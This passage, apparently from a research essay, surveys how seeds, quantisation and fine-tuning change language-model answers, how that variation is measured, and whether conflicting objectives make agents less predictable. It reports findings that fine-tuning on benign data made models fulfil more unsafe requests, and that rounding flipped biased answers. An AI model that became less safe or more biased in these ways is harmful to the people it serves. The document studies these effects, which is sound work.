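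The runs agreed much less on individual multiple-choice answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.7 near the start of training and about 0.5 for most of the rest. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, a score of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time. Scores on gender bias tests also varied considerably between seeds, though the researchers suspect that the tests are unreliable.

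These models are small, and most of the questions have one right answer, which leaves more accurate models less room to disagree. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found this pattern when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On judging whether film reviews were positive, where average accuracy was 95.7%, pairs of runs gave the same answer 98.1% of the time. On a small test of cause and effect, where average accuracy was 73.2%, they agreed only 67.6% of the time.

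Runs with similar accuracy can also disagree on individual answers. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, yet two runs disagreed on about 5% of the answers. Zhou, Savova and Wang report a task on which accuracy was about 90% but two runs were both right on only 52% of the questions. The 52% figure must be a mistake, because two models that are each right on 90% of the questions must both be right on at least 80%.

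None of these tasks sets one objective against another. Separate runs with high accuracy agree because they give the same right answers. In a hard choice, neither option is the right answer, so only the objective weights, or some other feature of the training, could make the runs agree.

### Rounding the parameters of a finished network

Rounding a trained network's parameters to save memory is usually called quantisation. A simple version divides the parameters into groups, spaces a fixed number of values evenly between the smallest and largest parameter in each group, and rounds every parameter to the nearest value. With b bits per parameter, there are 2ᵇ values. If a group runs from −0.15 to 0.15, 4 bits allow 16 values that are 0.02 apart, so rounding moves a parameter by at most 0.01. With 8 bits, there are 256 values and the largest possible change is about 0.0006.

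In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) simulated this kind of rounding in two small Qwen models. They gave each version the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions and always took the highest-scoring answer, so the differences between versions did not come from sampling.

| Model size | Versions compared | Accuracy | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 16-bit and 8-bit | 49.6% and 49.5% | 5.0% |
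| 0.6 billion parameters | 8-bit and 6-bit | 49.5% and 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8-bit and 4-bit | 49.5% and 36.8% | 50.6% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 8-bit and 6-bit | 67.5% and 67.6% | 9.8% |

When the smaller model went from 8 bits to 6, about 1,300 answers changed, but the number of correct answers rose by only about 25. Similar numbers of answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and others changed from one wrong answer to another. Comparing only the accuracy scores would miss most of these changes.

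Rounding seems to affect answers much as random noise does. Khan and T also added noise to the smaller model's parameters, with the same average size as the errors from 4-bit rounding. Rounding changed 51% of the answers, and five draws of noise changed between 45% and 68%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison, with noise added to the scores that a model gives each token. When noise and real compression changed the model's probabilities by the same overall amount, noise flipped a median of 14% more of the top choices.

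Small parameter changes, like small changes in objective weights, are likely to change an answer only if the alternatives were nearly tied. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes Almeida Felicio's results from 802 compressed copies of 19 language models. The share of top choices that changed was close to the average total variation distance between the original and compressed probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average distance of 0.05 would therefore go with changes in roughly 5% of the choices.

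Agents respond to damage in a similar way. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied a Minecraft-playing agent with 250 million parameters. They switched off individual attention outputs, which are internal signals that carry information from earlier frames. This changed the agent's actions only when it was already uncertain. For example, the agent often gave attacking a probability above 99.99% when a tree was directly in front of it, but it might give 40% to each direction when two similar targets were equally far to its left and right. The agent had trained for one main task, making a diamond pickaxe, so the two targets were more like equal options than incommensurable ones.

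Quantisation sometimes changes a model's answers very little. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared the first answers of a 4-bit model with those of the full-precision original and found that 39 out of 40 matched. However, if quantisation actually changed 10% of answers, a sample of 40 questions would still show at least 39 matches about 8% of the time.

### Quantisation and questions about bias

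The multiple-choice tests above mostly concern facts and everyday reasoning. Questions about social groups are closer to the value-laden choices that organ rules involve. The largest study of these questions is *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026). The researchers made five quantised versions of each of ten models and compared every version's answers with the original's on 13 sets of questions. For the sets with fixed options, they always selected the option that the model gave the highest average probability per token.

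Even where the overall bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased on two of the sets with fixed options, and 21% did on a set of open-ended conversations. The 21% figure is harder to trust because another language model judged the open-ended replies, and that judge was often wrong about changes in bias on some of the sets.

Uncertain answers were much more likely to change. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Answers with entropy above 0.66 changed 10% to 20% of the time, depending on the question set, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% of the time on most sets. The researchers also trained models to be less certain before quantising them, which increased the number of changes. This suggests that uncertainty is a cause of the changes, though they caution that the training may have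 altered other properties of the models.

The models showed such uncertainty on BBQ, one of the question sets. Its questions describe two people from different social groups without giving enough information to say, for example, which of them did something wrong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The models gave almost no probability to that answer, and their entropy was typically about 0.63, the value for an even split between the other two answers. They were therefore almost equally likely to blame either person, and rounding could change which one they named.

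The changes affected groups differently. Across the quantised versions of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3%, while those about men rose by 7%. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones, but using more bits did help. On average, 2% of overall bias scores changed significantly with 8 bits, compared with between 9% and 13% with the various 4-bit methods.

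Two smaller studies found similar effects. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) also used BBQ and found that quantisation could raise or lower the rate of biased answers, sometimes with little change in accuracy. Quantising to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 4.51 points in a Gemma model with one billion parameters but by only 0.33 points in one with 12 billion. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) examined decisions about gender and found that 4-bit quantisation changed individual answers more than most overall scores. In a related test of option order, one model's answers changed only where it had assigned a near-even average probability (0.42 to 0.56) to the person being female.

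In most of these tests, bias counts as an error, and some have an explicit correct answer such as "can't be determined", so the models are not weighing two legitimate objectives against each other. The results still matter for hard choices because they show that rounding can reverse an answer about people when a model has no firm preference. But a reversal doesn't show that objectives are incommensurable, and neither does high policy entropy.

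### Further training

Fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's parameters, but it can also alter behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on question-and-answer sets of 14,624 examples each, with all safety-related questions removed, yet the models fulfilled many more unsafe requests afterwards. A developer who fine-tuned a model to answer general questions could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

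To find out what caused this, the researchers replaced the human-written answers with answers from the Llama model itself and trained it on those. The questions and the training method stayed the same, but the model was much less harmful than after training on the human answers. With one of the two question sets, it became slightly safer than the original model after the first pass through the data. The content or style of the answers therefore seems to matter more than retraining itself.

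*Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) found that further training had side effects on a model's answers to moral questions. It compared a base model with two copies, one trained further on truthful text and the other on text containing false claims. All three took Moral Scenarios, a multiple-choice test about whether people's actions are wrong. After truthful training, the share of questions on which the model picked option D rose from 24.2% to 40.6%. The share on which it chose the same answer regardless of the order of the options fell from 75.7% to 55.7% after truthful training and to 63.5% after training on false claims.

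The order of the options determined which trained copy seemed better at moral questions. Across four orders, the difference in their scores ranged from 13.3 points in favour of one copy to 8.4 points in favour of the other. When the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to pick particular letters, the difference in the standard order shrank to 0.9 points. Much of the apparent change in moral judgement was therefore a change in that tendency. Moral Scenarios also has an answer key, unlike the hard choices that rules A and B present.

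## Measuring how much outputs vary

Researchers have several measures of how much outputs vary, which an accuracy score does not show. Some require an answer key, so they cannot be used for a choice between incommensurable options.

### Pairwise disagreement

The simplest measure compares two models, h and h′, case by case:

disagreement = (cases on which h and h′ choose differently) / (all cases).

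It needs no answer key, so a developer can use it on hard choices. To get a typical figure for a recipe, the developer trains several models with different seeds and averages over all the pairs. If a share q of runs chooses A in some case and the rest choose B, two runs picked at random disagree with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

This is 0 when every run agrees and 0.5 when the runs split evenly.

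The average doesn't show where the disagreement occurs. A figure of 10% could mean that about one run in 19 differs from the rest on every case, or that the runs split evenly on a fifth of the cases and agree completely on the others. In the second situation, a developer could send that fifth to people. The measure also doesn't reflect what is at stake, since it counts a switch between two nearly identical rules as much as a switch from A to B.

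### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Predictive multiplicity is the existence of equally accurate models that give different outputs for the same case. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure it. They start from a baseline model h₀ with error rate R(h₀) and collect every model of the same type whose error rate is at most R(h₀) + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. Call this set S. For n cases x₁ to xₙ,

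ambiguity = (1/n) × Σᵢ max over h in S of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in S of (1/n) × Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one competing model's output differs from the baseline's. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases whose output could change if the developer replaced the baseline with a single competing model.

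In one toy example, 100 cases fall into four groups of 25, and four models tie for the best accuracy. Each model is wrong about a different group, so any two models disagree on two groups and discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because, for every case, at least one other model contradicts the baseline.

Marx and colleagues also computed both measures on ProPublica's COMPAS dataset, which researchers use to predict whether people will commit another crime. A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on the choice of model.

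Accuracy limits discrepancy. With two possible predictions, one of the models must be wrong whenever they differ, so the differences cannot outnumber the two models' errors added together:

discrepancy ≤ 2R(h₀) + ε.

With a 5% error rate and a tolerance of 1%, switching from the baseline to any one competitor could change at most 11% of predictions. Ambiguity has no such limit, because different competitors can differ from the baseline on different cases.

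Both measures describe the worst case. They can include competitors that ordinary training would almost never produce, so ambiguity can be high even if retraining rarely changes the answers. Marx and colleagues warn that counting conflicts in only a sample of models may understate the problem. They were able to search the whole set S because their models were simple linear ones.

Many models output a probability instead of a yes or no. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict only if the probability changes by at least a chosen amount δ. With δ = 0.10, a move from 0.55 to 0.95 counts, but a move from 0.49 to 0.51 does not, even though it changes which answer is more likely.

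A hard choice has no error rate, but a developer could define competing models as those whose total score is within a set tolerance of the best. With a weight of 0.50 on lives saved, rule B scores 0.610, rule A 0.600 and rule C 0.585. A tolerance of 0.010 admits policies that choose A or B, and a tolerance of 0.025 also admits those that choose C. But the developer has to fix the weight first, because at a weight of 0.40, A trails B by 0.072 and is excluded under either tolerance.

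### Agreement on a single case

Someone affected by a decision may care less about the average than about whether another training run would have decided their own case differently. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this for medical images. If n_c of M models choose option c for a case, the share of pairs that agree is

PPA = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1)).

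With few options, some models must agree however evenly they split. The researchers therefore rescale the result so that 0 is the lowest agreement possible and 1 is unanimity:

APPA = (PPA − PPA_min) / (1 − PPA_min).

Suppose that 18 of 50 agents choose A and 32 choose B. PPA is (18 × 17 + 32 × 31) / (50 × 49), or 0.53. An even split would give 0.49, so APPA is 0.08, which is close to the minimum. But if the agents could also have chosen C, the lowest possible PPA falls to 0.32 and APPA rises to 0.31, even though the agents made the same choices. APPA values are therefore hard to compare unless the options are the same.

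In their main experiments, Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of dataset and network design, varying only the random starting parameters of the last layer. The share of images on which the 50 networks disagreed at all ranged from 1.2% in one set of blood-cell images to 50% in one set of breast ultrasounds. Even unanimous diagnoses could be wrong. Many networks gave the same wrong answer for some images, particularly chest X-rays, and a measure of agreement cannot detect such errors.

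A label such as "stable" also depends on the number of runs. If 1% of all possible runs on a case would give a different answer from the rest, 50 runs will still all give the same answer about 61% of the time.

The networks may not have been equally accurate. The researchers treated two networks as indistinguishable if the confidence intervals for their error rates overlapped, which they acknowledge is a lenient test. The breast ultrasound test set had only 156 images, so for one design, where the best network's error rate was 9.6%, another network could have had an error rate of nearly 21.8% and still counted as indistinguishable. They also used McNemar's test, which compares two networks image by image, and found only 41% of the other networks indistinguishable from the best one, though picking the best of 50 after seeing the results exaggerates its lead.

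### When disagreement matches the error rate

For some tasks, the disagreement between two training runs is a good estimate of how often each run is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different seeds and found that the two disagreed about as often as each was wrong. On a standard set of small photographs, networks that differed only in the order of their training data had an average error of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2% of images. Two classifiers with the same error rate could disagree on anything from no images, if they made identical mistakes, to twice the error rate, if they never made a mistake on the same image.

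Jiang and colleagues prove that the two figures match if the runs, taken together, are calibrated, meaning that an answer chosen by 70% of runs, for example, is correct 70% of the time.

1. Take all the cases in which a share q of runs chooses the first answer. Two runs disagree on such a case with probability 2q(1 − q).
2. By calibration, the first answer is correct in a share q of these cases. In those, a run is wrong with probability 1 − q.
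3. In the remaining share 1 − q, the second answer is correct, and a run is wrong with probability q.
4. The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is also 2q(1 − q).

With this method, a developer could estimate accuracy without an answer key. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the method is circular, because calibration can differ from one dataset to another and checking it on new data requires the correct answers. They also found that calibration gets worse as the models disagree more, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method loses its purpose without prior knowledge of calibration, but they think developers can usually assume good calibration when new cases resemble the training data.

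For a hard choice, the method fails at the second step because neither answer is correct. In the earlier calculation with seed errors of 0.02, two runs disagreed about rules A and B 46% of the time at an objective weight of 0.50 and 1.1% of the time at 0.40. Both weights are admissible and B is no better than A, so these figures are not error rates, and they don't show that the agents were unreliable at 0.50 or nearly perfect at 0.40.

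Treating human choices as the correct answers would not help. The undecided official, who draws a new admissible weight before each choice, picks A 42% of the time. If 42% of agents also picked A, an agent would differ from the official about 49% of the time, the same rate at which two agents would differ from each other. The equality would hold even though nobody had made a mistake.

### Bias and variance

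Another approach divides a model's average error into consistent mistakes and inconsistency:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an agent is asked the same question many times and chooses A in 36% of its answers and B in the rest. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the average answer is 0.36 and the variance is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23. Bias is the distance from the average answer to the correct one, and the total error is bias² plus variance. If B is correct, bias² is 0.36² = 0.13 and the total error is 0.36. If A is correct, bias² is 0.64² = 0.41 and the total error is 0.64.

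Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to study how language models fail. Their main measure is

error-incoherence = total variance / total error,

summed over a set of questions. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if all its errors come from inconsistency. In the example above, it is 0.64 if B is correct and 0.36 if A is. The agent behaves identically in both cases, so for a hard choice, where neither is correct, the measure has no value. The variance of 0.23 needs no answer key and remains usable.

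The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Variance made up a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

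Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several o4-mini answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of capable AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. All the models they tested date from 2025, so this is an extrapolation. It also assumes a sensible training objective. They say their tasks involved little misspecification of the reward, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if the reward is wrong.

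The bigger limitation for predicting what a training recipe will produce is that each measurement used one fixed model, so it missed variation between training runs. The older use of the split would detect this variation, because researchers retrain the model many times and take the variance across runs.

### Separating the objective weights from the seed

A developer can separate the effects of the objective weights, the seed and the random draws made while answering by training a model for every combination of several weights and several seeds, then putting the same question to each model many times. Let p(w, s) be the probability that the model with objective weight w and seed s chooses A. The variance of the choice then has three parts:

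- from the objective weights: the variance, across weights, of the average of p over seeds
- from the seeds: the variance of p across seeds at one weight, averaged over the weights
- from repeated answers: the average of p(1 − p).

The organ rules show how this works with invented numbers. Suppose each trained agent always gives the same answer, so repeated answers add no variance, and the seed errors are 0.02 as before. At a weight of 0.40, 0.5% of runs choose A, and at 0.60, 96.7% do. The average is 48.6%, which gives a total variance of 0.2498. Each rate is about 0.481 from the average, and squaring this gives 0.2311, the variance due to the objective weights. This is about 93% of the total.

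| Objective weights compared | Variance from the weights | Variance from the seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.50 only | 0% | 100% |

The shares depend on which weights the developer compares, so a statement such as "most of the variation comes from the seed" means little unless it specifies those weights. Small experiments can also mislead. If 36% of runs choose A, the difference in the share of A choices between two groups of five runs at the same weight has a standard deviation of 0.30. A developer who trained one group at a weight of 0.50 and the other at 0.51 could easily mistake a chance difference of that size for an effect of the weight.

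Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, used a similar design but varied the text the model learned to imitate instead of the objective weights. Han fine-tuned a Qwen model with three seeds for each kind of text, then asked it questions about social groups without giving it enough information to answer them. Compared with the original model, training on short, plainly formatted answers raised the share of these questions the model answered by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Training on the longer, unedited answers to the same prompts lowered it by 1.53 points. The results for the two kinds of text did not overlap.

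The difference between the two groups is suggestive, but each group had only three runs. If the text made no difference, the groups would still separate completely, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time. Results for another kind of text, meant to be short but still cautious, varied widely across its three seeds.

A developer who chooses the objective weight with the highest score may be choosing one that had a lucky seed. Jain and Linares (2026) argue in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* that any claim about training settings should concern their average score over seeds. They had a language model search for good settings for training spacecraft controllers, then retrained the best candidate with fresh seeds before accepting it. If ten settings are equally good and seeds move each score by a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 0.031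 too high, which is three times B's lead over A at a weight of 0.50.

### How large the training noise can be

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, published in August 2026, measured the effect of the random seed on a language model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Three runs with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions, a range of 7.7 points and a standard deviation of 4.4. This variation was larger than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured. They had spent several weeks building new training data to fix a problem that might have been noise.

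They describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice the sampling error, which was ±3.4 points. Sampling error here means the uncertainty about which 1,000 questions happened to be in the test, so retraining can matter more than the choice of test questions. The comparison did not measure how much repeated answers from the same model vary, so it does not show how that variation compares with the effect of retraining.

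The factor of two is also very rough. Two of the three runs were almost identical, so the whole range comes from one bad run, which did poorly on logic and often failed to give its answer in the requested format. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 4.4 from three runs is compatible with a true value from about 2.3 to 28. All three models reasoned in Greek, however, so the language of the reasoning was much easier to predict than the score.

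### How many runs are enough

Suppose a developer trains ten agents and none of them shows some unwanted behaviour. If a share p of all runs would show it, the chance of seeing none in ten is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten clean runs are compatible with a problem that occurs in up to a quarter of all runs. The upper limit is 63% after three clean runs and 5.8% after 50, and it takes 299 clean runs to bring it below 1%. Asking one trained agent more questions does not increase the number of runs.

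Small experiments usually miss rare behaviours. One of the 512 agents in the maze experiments behaved unusually. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 2% chance of including such an agent, and a 95% chance would take more than 1,500 runs. The rate is uncertain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate between 0.005% and 1.1%, so the chance in ten runs could be as high as 10%.

Estimating the share of runs that choose A takes fewer runs. If that share is q and there are n runs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n). When q is near 0.36, 89 runs give a margin of 10 percentage points, and halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

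To compare two recipes, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses a standard formula for the number of seeds per recipe:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)².

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 5% significance level. With σ = 4.4, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 seeds per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40. The researchers could not afford either. Repeating the full training this often is even less realistic for models that cost far more to train, so developers will usually have to use smaller models or repeat only the final stage.

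### Small improvements as a probe

The small improvement test suggests an experiment on agents. A developer trains many of them and records how often they choose A over B. The developer then has them choose between B and A+, the slightly better version of A, and finally between A+ and A. If A and B were exactly equal and the agents made no errors, every agent would choose A+ over B.

The table compares three invented groups of agents. In the first, each agent draws a new weight between 0.4 and 0.6 before every choice and makes no errors. The agents in the other two groups have a fixed weight and seed errors of 0.02. In the last group, A and B tie at that weight.

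| Agents | A over B | A+ over B | A+ over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight redrawn for each choice, no errors | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| Weight fixed at 0.50, seed errors | 36% | 64% | 76% |
| Weight fixed at the tie, seed errors | 50% | 76% | 76% |

All three groups vary in their choices, even after the improvement. As with the undecided and careless officials, we cannot tell from the columns for B whether the agents lack a fixed ranking or apply one with errors. The last column is a better indication of the noise in training, but it may understate the noise in the comparison with B, because a network's errors on two similar options are likely to be in the same direction.

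Better training would also help tell the groups apart. If the seed errors fell to 0.005, the agents at the tie would choose A+ over B 99.8% of the time and those with a weight of 0.50 would do so 92% of the time, while the agents that redraw their weight would stay at 58%.

Even then, the developer would have learned only how the agents set their weights. Whether A and B are incommensurable depends on which weights are admissible, and the agents can use weights that no one could defend.

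## Whether conflicting objectives make outputs less predictable

When two options are incommensurable, the values at stake do not determine which one an agent should choose. One could easily infer from this that nobody can predict which one the agent will choose. That argument has four premises.

1. Incommensurable values permit several weightings of the objectives.
2. An agent that acts must in effect settle on one weighting.
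3. Where the permitted weightings favour different options, the values do not determine the output.
4. Details of training therefore determine the output, and the output varies with them.

If all four were true, agents would be less predictable in hard choices than in others. The argument is mostly right about values but makes a mistake about training.

### From values to a choice

Most accounts of incommensurability are compatible with several weightings being permitted. Wang lists pure utilitarianism and strict rankings of principles, like John Rawls's, as exceptions because they supposedly leave no hard choices. Epistemicists also reject this, but even on their view, a developer who cannot find out how the values compare still has to choose among the weightings that seem reasonable. The argument can therefore proceed with "leave open" in place of "permit".

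An agent does not have to settle on one weighting. An agent that picks rule A over rule B behaves as if its weight on lives saved were above 0.516, but many weights meet that condition. An agent that judges each rule by its lowest score picks rule C, which no weighting selects. An agent could also use a different weighting each time, like the undecided official. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted a language model's repeated choices better than a single ranking did. A weaker premise would be enough for the argument: an agent that acts needs some way of choosing that the values do not supply.

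The third premise follows from the definition of incommensurable options. But the values still rule out some options. No permitted weighting ranks A above A+, so anyone who knows that an agent respects these values can predict that it will not choose A when A+ is available.

The last premise is the weak one, for two reasons. First, "details of training" include both deliberate choices, such as an objective weight of 0.40 that an engineer set and wrote down, and chance, such as the random seed. If the values do not determine the output, something else must, but that could be the engineer's recorded choice, which a forecaster can look up. Second, the premise assumes that an output will vary with whatever determines it. The weight on lives saved determines whether the agent picks A or B, yet the agent picks B at both 0.40 and 0.50.

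### Two counterexamples

An agent with one fixed weighting and a wide margin is predictable even in a hard choice. At a weight of 0.40, B scores 0.072 higher than A, and with the seed errors of 0.02 assumed earlier, 99.5% of training runs produce an agent that chooses B. If better training halved those errors, fewer than one run in a million would produce an agent that chooses A, even though the two rules would still be incommensurable.

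Language models can be just as predictable when the values or preferences they must apply don't determine the answer as when they do. In the bundle questions from Hosseini and colleagues, a forecaster who knew that the models favoured the bundle with the single best item could have predicted nearly all of the models' answers.

In the footbridge dilemma, pushing one man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing several others. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) collected 100 answers from each model to each of several wordings of the dilemma. Models without step-by-step reasoning never gave the utilitarian answer, which is to push the man. Reasoning models gave it 43% to 71% of the time on the wordings that described the scene. All the models faced the same conflict of values, but only the reasoning models were hard to predict. The others might still give the utilitarian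 answer occasionally, since 100 answers without one are compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

The second counterexample is an agent whose outputs vary even though its options are equally good on a single scale. Suppose its only objective is to leave a building quickly, and two corridors of the same length lead out. Small training errors will send about half of the runs down each corridor, so two runs will take different corridors half the time. That is slightly more than the 46% for A and B at a weight of 0.50, even though this agent has no conflicting objectives.

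Runs can also disagree when the options aren't equal. If a copy of A with both scores raised by 0.010 replaced B, the choice would be easy for a person, but two runs would still disagree 46% of the time, assuming the errors in the two totals are independent.

Many factual questions also produce varied answers. *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) reports that when researchers asked an unchanged model the same questions in different prompt formats, more than 50% of answers were inconsistent on several tests of factual errors, although accuracy stayed stable.

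A model that is indifferent between two options can still answer predictably. According to *Utility Engineering* (2025), many language models in this position always pick the option labelled A, or always the one labelled B. In one example, GPT-4o chose between a car and an alternative, and always picked whichever was labelled A. When the researchers reduced the amount offered as the alternative, it consistently picked the car. Before that change, someone who knew the order of the options could have predicted every answer, but without knowing the order they could have done no better than chance.

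### What the argument does support

An output can be hard to predict from the objectives alone but easy to predict once their exact weights are known. Suppose one forecaster knows only that the weight on lives saved is between 0.4 and 0.6, and treats every value in that range as equally likely. The best forecast is then a 42% chance of A, and its squared error averages about 0.24, nearly as high as for a coin toss. A second forecaster, who knows that the weight is 0.40, has an average squared error of about 0.005.

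Developers who share the same values may therefore build agents that behave differently. If two developers each picked a weight at random from the admissible range, their agents would choose differently between A and B almost half the time, even if each agent's choice stayed the same across training runs.

Outputs vary with the seed only if the margin is small or the training signal leaves the choice undetermined. In the second case, outputs can vary even when each trained agent has a clear preference, as happened with the agents that learned from rules giving equal scores to lives saved and fairness.

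Hard choices may make small score gaps and unsettled priorities more common. If people split 58 to 42 between two options, a reward model fitted with the logit formula learns a gap of only ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, between their scores (with τ set to 1). A 99 to 1 split gives a gap of 4.6. Developers who cannot agree on a priority may also leave it out of their instructions, so training doesn't settle it. But people also split over equal options and difficult factual questions, and developers can leave those unsettled too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether value conflicts make real systems less predictable.

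### Conflicting principles in training data

Developers often train language models on people's choices between two replies, or on a written list of principles. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often such principles conflict. They used two public datasets of paired replies, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, in which people had marked the reply they preferred. For each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty, GPT-4o then judged which reply followed it better, if either did.

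The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or none favoured either. Where the principles agreed, people still chose the other reply in 28.9% of pairs in Anthropic's data and, when judging the replies overall, in 14.4% of pairs in the Peking data. Some of these cases may be GPT-4o's mistakes, but the figures suggest that training data can be inconsistent even when principles don't conflict.

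Buyl and colleagues also ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed in conflicts. They measured the difference between two rankings as the share of principle pairs ordered differently, which would average 50% for unrelated rankings. Reward models that the researchers trained on the human choices differed from people on 14% to 21% of pairs. Language models trained with those reward models differed from people on 44% to 71%. This suggests a forecaster who knew the annotators' priorities could predict the reward model's priorities fairly well but would learn little about the language model's.

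That conclusion needs caution because the Llama model's figures were almost as high before this training as after it. On Anthropic's data, the model also contradicted agreed principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance. The models compared two replies rather than writing their own, and the smaller ones may have done this badly.

Wang objects that conflicts between principles, as Buyl and colleagues define them, are not the same as incommensurability. The principles of maximising apples and maximising oranges would conflict over the two fruit bundles from Wang's earlier example, even for a shopper who is indifferent between the bundles. The 15% to 20% may therefore include pairs of equally good replies and pairs in which one reply is clearly better overall.

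### Different models facing the same conflict

The largest comparison of models is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had exhibited in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs.

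Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus rated every answer from 0, for strongly opposing the value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. The researchers measured disagreement as

disagreement = the larger, over the two values, of the standard deviation of the twelve ratings.

Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models. On more than 220,000, at least two models differed significantly. On the remaining quarter or so (up to 80,000 requests), no two models differed significantly despite the conflicting objectives.

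Some of the disagreement was between models from the same developer. OpenAI publishes a model specification, which sets out how its models should behave. Three judge models found by majority vote that all five OpenAI models had failed to comply clearly with it on 1.1% of a random sample of requests. The rate was 5.1% among requests on which those five models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement helps to locate contradictions in the specification. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions and avoid helping with dangerous requests, so when a request is ambiguous, either helping or refusing may break a rule.

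This fits the idea that conflicting principles leave the training signal undetermined but does not establish it, because harder requests could lead to both more varied answers and more rule-breaking. The judges also disagreed on 23% to 32% of answers.

Conflicting principles did not always produce varied answers. When a user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, all the OpenAI models refused. Zhang and colleagues attribute the refusals to principles about factual accuracy, and note that refusing violates other principles, such as presenting perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. A forecaster could have predicted the refusal from the models' earlier behaviour, but not from the written principles alone.

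The OpenAI models differ in size, data and training method, so their disagreements provide little evidence about the effect of a new seed. The measure also uses one answer from each model, so some of the apparent differences between models could be sampling variation.

### Repeated answers to the same dilemma

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, separated those two sources of variation. They took 2,939 accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each case three times, choosing from five verdicts about who was at fault.

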